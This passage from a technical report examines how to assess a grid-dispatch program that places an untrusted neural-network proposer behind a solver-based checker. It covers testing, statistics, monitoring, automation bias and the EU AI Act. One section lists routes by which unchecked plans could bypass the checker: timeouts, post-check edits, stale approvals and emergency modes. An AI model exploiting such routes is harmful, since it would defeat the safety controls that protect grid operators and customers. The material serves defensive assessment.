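| Lean proofs | A formal statement and its definitions | Kernel, axioms, and a person's reading of the statement | None | The statement stays unproved | Which argument readers have to learn from |
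| Translation validation | The original program | Validator and the rules of both languages | The time allowed for a build | Code without the rejected change | Speed and size of the program |
| AI-written code with proofs | Written conditions on the program | Proof checker, compiler and conditions | Usually none | A person writes the code | Anything the conditions omit, often including speed |
| Planning with external critics | Rules that people have approved | Critics and rules | A set number of attempts | No plan, or a conventional planner | Which valid plan people see |
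| Language models that call grid solvers | Grid limits and the engineer's request | Solver, both kinds of check, and the inputs | Depends on the study | A failure message | Which study runs, and what the report emphasizes |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Acceptable effects on the world | Verifier, world model and specification | Depends on the use | A simpler, safer mode | Every effect that the specification allows |

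## Judging a proposed deployment

Suppose a vendor offers a grid operator a dispatch program that uses a neural network to propose dispatches and a solver as a fallback, and promises that the network can't cause an unsafe dispatch. An assessor, such as the operator's engineer or a regulator, can examine that promise in five steps: state the claim, identify the trusted base, look for ways to bypass the checker, test the program, and monitor it in use.

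### State the claim

The claim has to be specific enough for an observation to contradict it. An example is that, whatever the network outputs, every dispatch the program releases satisfies the listed DC limits at the forecast demand, costs at most 1% more than the cheapest plan for the same data, and arrives within five minutes.

The assessor should ask for the written specification, the name of the person who approved it, and a list of what it leaves out, such as AC limits. The vendor's claim should also cover hours when no feasible plan exists. If the vendor responds with the neural network's average accuracy, the claim fails this first check, because a good average doesn't rule out a single bad dispatch.

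A proposed deployment should also state its expected benefit. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a guide to AI readiness for utilities and grid operators, starts by mapping what the utility can already do and where AI could fill a gap. A learned proposer should be compared with the best simple alternative, using the same solver for both. On the Irish system, a rule that switched units on in order of cost did nearly as well as a learned warm start.

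### Draw the trusted base

The assessor lists every program, file and data feed that can change a verdict or an accepted plan, then asks of each whether an error in it could let a bad plan pass. An error in the database of line limits could, but an error in the neural network's weights should not.

Reviewers should ask for a diagram of the trusted base that engineers have traced from the running code and settings, with the names of the people who can edit each item. It should include settings such as a tolerance that a shift engineer can raise from 1% to 5%. The deployment fails this step if the neural network is part of the trusted base, perhaps because it also forecasts the demand used in the check, or if the diagram includes the checker's code but omits the data it uses.

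If the checker calls the solver's own routine for computing line flows, a bug in that routine can cause errors in both. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience with digital control equipment in nuclear plants, where the main concern about simultaneous failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence there is to use different designs.

### Look for routes around the checker

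The guarantee assumes that the proposer reaches the equipment only through checked proposals. To test this, the assessor starts at the generators and works backwards, asking which accounts can send them instructions. In a test copy of the system, someone should then try to send an unchecked plan from the network's account. Some routes are easier to miss:

- The checker may run out of time. If the program then releases the plan anyway, a slow check becomes no check.
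- Another program may alter the plan after the check, by rounding it or converting its units.
- The approval may go stale. A plan can pass at 10:00 and reach the generators at 10:03, after a line has failed.
- An emergency mode may skip the check, probably in the hours when the grid is under most strain.

A digital signature deals with the second route and limits the third. The checker signs the exact plan it tested and adds an expiry time, and the dispatch system rejects any plan that has been altered or has expired. An emergency mode may be unavoidable, but it is a sign of failure if its use leaves no record.

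### Replace the proposer

The most direct test is to replace the neural network's proposals with random outputs, one constant plan, and deliberately bad plans, and compare the results with the network's on the same cases. Refusals and running time should change a great deal, but no released plan should break a rule in any of the runs. A separate program has to count the violations, because a faulty checker would miss the same ones again. If violations appear only without the network, the checker has a flaw that the network's good proposals had concealed.

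Random outputs are the weakest of these tests, because most are so wrong that almost any check would reject them. A constant plan of 100 MW from A and 50 MW from B is a better test, because it is correct at a demand of 150 MW but falls short at 151 MW. The most useful bad plans are nearly right, such as one that takes 89 MW from A and 61 MW from C, which meets the 150 MW demand but exceeds C's limit by 1 MW.

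Malformed outputs also belong in the set. Standard computer arithmetic includes a value called "not a number", and every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. A checker that refuses a plan when an output is above its limit will therefore accept this value, while a checker that accepts a plan only when every output is at or below its limit will refuse it.

The assessor can also find out whether the bad plans are thorough enough by deleting one rule at a time from a copy of the checker and running the plans through it again. If deleting a line's limit changes no verdict, none of the plans tested that limit.

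Plans with no violations can still differ in who gets paid, so the second test compares the chosen plans and each plant's payments with those from a neutral start, as described earlier. Comparing neutral runs with each other first shows how much payments vary without learned hints. In the earlier example with 276 plants, keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% requires a threshold of about 3.7 standard errors. A 90% chance of detecting A's average shift of $200 then takes about 1,200 cases. The deployment fails the test if a shift exceeds the threshold and appears again in a fresh set of cases.

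In the third test, the assessor sets the checker to refuse every proposal at peak load, replaying the hardest hours of the past year and letting the proposer use its full time allowance before each refusal. The deployment fails if the fallback misses a deadline or if staff loosen the tolerance to get through the test. The test should use the production machines, and the operator should repeat it on a schedule, because a fallback that rarely runs can fail for simple reasons, such as an expired software licence or a server that another team has taken over.

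### What a clean test record supports

Suppose the assessor finds no violations in 3,000 independent cases. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^3000

At p = 0.1% this probability is about 5%, and it is smaller at higher rates. The record therefore supports a rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. For any large number n of clean cases, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n.

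| Test record | Highest rate compatible with it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No violations in 3,000 independent cases | 0.10% |
| One violation in 3,000 independent cases | 0.16% |
| No violations in the 150 congested cases among them | 2.0% |
| No violations in 3,000 cases that are worth only ten independent ones | 26% |

The last row matters because 3,000 consecutive five-minute dispatches cover only ten and a half days, and dispatches on the same day have much in common. Cases drawn from different seasons and outage conditions provide much stronger evidence.

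Even the 0.1% limit would allow about two bad dispatches a week. Supporting a rate below one a year would take about 315,000 independent cases, the number of dispatches in three years. The safety argument therefore has to rest on the design of the checker, but sampling can expose a false assumption in it. If violations should be impossible according to the argument and the test finds one, the assessor should look for the cause before running more cases, even though the estimated rate has barely changed.

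### Monitor it, and keep records that someone can replay

| Quantity to log | How to record it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | By load level, season and version of the network | A jump after retraining, or a sudden fall, which may mean that the check has become weaker |
| Certified gap | Every value, in dollars as well as percent | Many plans just inside the tolerance, or any negative gap |
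| Time to answer | The longest times, including the fallback's | The slowest cases drift towards the deadline |
| Violations found later | From AC studies and metered demand | A cause that the specification doesn't cover |
| Manual changes | Overrides, bypasses and changes of tolerance | Clusters at peak load |

Many utilities may struggle to keep such records. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) argues that AI systems are hard to reproduce partly because models can give different outputs for the same input, and partly because the systems depend on data and configurations.

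Separating the proposer from the checker makes part of the audit easy, because an auditor can confirm that a plan was correctly approved without reproducing the network's calculation. To rerun the check, the auditor needs the plan, the data, the certificate, the specification and the checker's version.

Explaining why the operator got that plan and not another acceptable one is harder, because the auditor also needs the network's weights, the random seeds and the solver's settings. A solver that stops after a fixed number of seconds may return a different schedule on a faster machine, so the operator should record where it stopped or, if the solver allows, limit the amount of work instead of the time.

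### What grid operators use AI for in 2026

PJM held a meeting in October 2026 on applying AI to its work. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, describes one tool already in use, Google's HyperQ, which helps staff review applications from new power plants. Khan lists other tasks AI could help with, including outage planning, forecasting and measuring how well plants follow dispatch instructions. Khan rules out autonomous operation of the grid and considers the operator's discretion more important than ever.

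Utilities, which run local networks and serve customers, report a similar mix of uses. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity use, and Consolidated Edison also uses it for customer service and inspections. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding tools closer to the control room, including some that support operators in real time.

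None of these accounts documents a learned proposer in live dispatch or unit commitment. The results in earlier sections come from test grids, simulations and a competition. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no operator uses a learned proposer, because a vendor might build a learned warm start into its solver without describing it publicly.

On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file within 60 days an inventory of all their uses of AI, along with their policies and procedures. Regulators may learn more from these inventories, but they would still have to ask what an entry such as "AI-assisted scheduling" means. It could mean a warm start, which leaves the solver's guarantee intact, or fixed decisions, which can remove the guarantee on cost.

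### How people treat a plan marked as checked

Khan's emphasis on discretion assumes that an operator will notice a bad recommendation, but experiments on other tasks give reason to doubt this. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a simulated flight task in which some participants had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Those participants missed events that the aid failed to mention, and sometimes followed its advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

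That experiment did not involve grid operators or a "checked" label, so the size of the effect in a control room is uncertain. A label could plausibly strengthen the effect by suggesting that someone has already done the work. With 288 dispatches a day, an operator also has little time to examine each one. An assessor should therefore give human approval little weight as a safeguard unless the operator has information that the checker lacked, such as a phone call from a crew working on a line.

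The operator can measure the label's effect on staff in a training simulator. Instructors would include plans that pass the check but conflict with something on another screen, then compare how often staff notice the conflict with and without the label. A label that reads "DC limits passed with 10:05 data, AC limits not tested" instead of showing a green tick may also help staff see what they still need to consider.

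### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities that use such systems have until August 2, 2030 to comply, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The recital on the exemption for systems already in use doesn't mention retraining, so an operator who retrains a network every week can't be sure how long the exemption lasts.

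Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. A proposer meant to save time has no such purpose. A new clause also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization, but the next clause removes that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

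The proposer's legal status may therefore depend on the rest of the arrangement. If the checker is sound and the fallback finishes in time, a bad proposal only causes a delay. But if the operator lacks the capacity to handle many rejected proposals at once, a failure of the same proposer could leave the grid without a usable dispatch. The peak-load test provides evidence for the legal question as well as the engineering one.

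The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, before the amendment, takes a narrower view. For critical infrastructure, a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, so systems that only optimize cost or efficiency do not qualify. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The category covers only organizations that a member state has designated as critical.

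None of the European Commission's examples for electricity is a dispatch proposer. The closest is software that forecasts grid imbalances. The Commission accepts that forecast errors could lead to poor dispatch and affect stability, but does not classify the software as high-risk, because the link to harm is indirect. This classification is hard to reconcile with the second half of the July definition if a failure could endanger people. The examples also classify similar systems differently. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check.

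A system in the high-risk category can still be exempt from the duties if it only performs a preparatory task. Under the draft, this covers tasks such as indexing and searching, but not any system that produces a specific recommendation for the case at hand. A complete schedule looks like a specific recommendation. A search order looks more like preparation, but it can affect which plan the solver returns, and the draft doesn't settle how to treat a hint that only a solver uses. Calling the proposer a separate module may not help, because the draft assesses AI systems together when their joint output materially influences a decision. Adding human approval does not change the classification.

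It is also unclear whether every proposer is legally an AI system. In separate guidelines from February 2025, the Commission excluded from the definition some machine-learning models that speed up established optimization methods with learned approximations, heuristics or search strategies, as long as they do no more than basic data processing. The exclusion might cover a small network that ranks on/off choices, but probably not a language model that decides which units to fix. A learned checker is more likely than either to count as a safety component, since its purpose is to stop harmful plans.

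### Reliability, functional-safety and aviation standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets North America's mandatory reliability standards, which regulate what operators must achieve more than how they calculate it. For example, TOP-001 requires each transmission operator to ensure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and TOP-010 requires procedures for handling poor data and poor analysis. The operator keeps these duties whatever software proposed the dispatch. Neither standard has a category for an untrusted component behind a checker, so an operator gets no formal credit for keeping the learned model out of the trusted base.

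Functional-safety standards do give such credit. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, lets an ordinary control system go without a safety rating if independent protection carries the safety requirement. The designer then cannot claim a dangerous failure rate for the ordinary system below one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, however good its record. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, lets designers put the strictest safety requirement entirely on one component and develop the other under normal quality management, provided that the two are sufficiently independent. A monitor could carry the safety requirement in such a design, and a learned controller could be developed under normal quality management.

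Aviation has a standard for this purpose, ASTM F3269, which describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex aircraft function with runtime assurance, so that the safety argument depends on the monitor and the recovery function. The Federal Aviation Administration has been more cautious with its first AI system for managing airspace, which it put into service in September 2026. Grosvenor and colleagues report that human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

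An operator who borrows these standards for dispatch has to extend the safety requirement to the fallback. Many machines can stop safely when their monitor intervenes, but a grid can't stop without cutting off its customers. Protective relays can disconnect an endangered line whatever plan the software released, but the power then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn.
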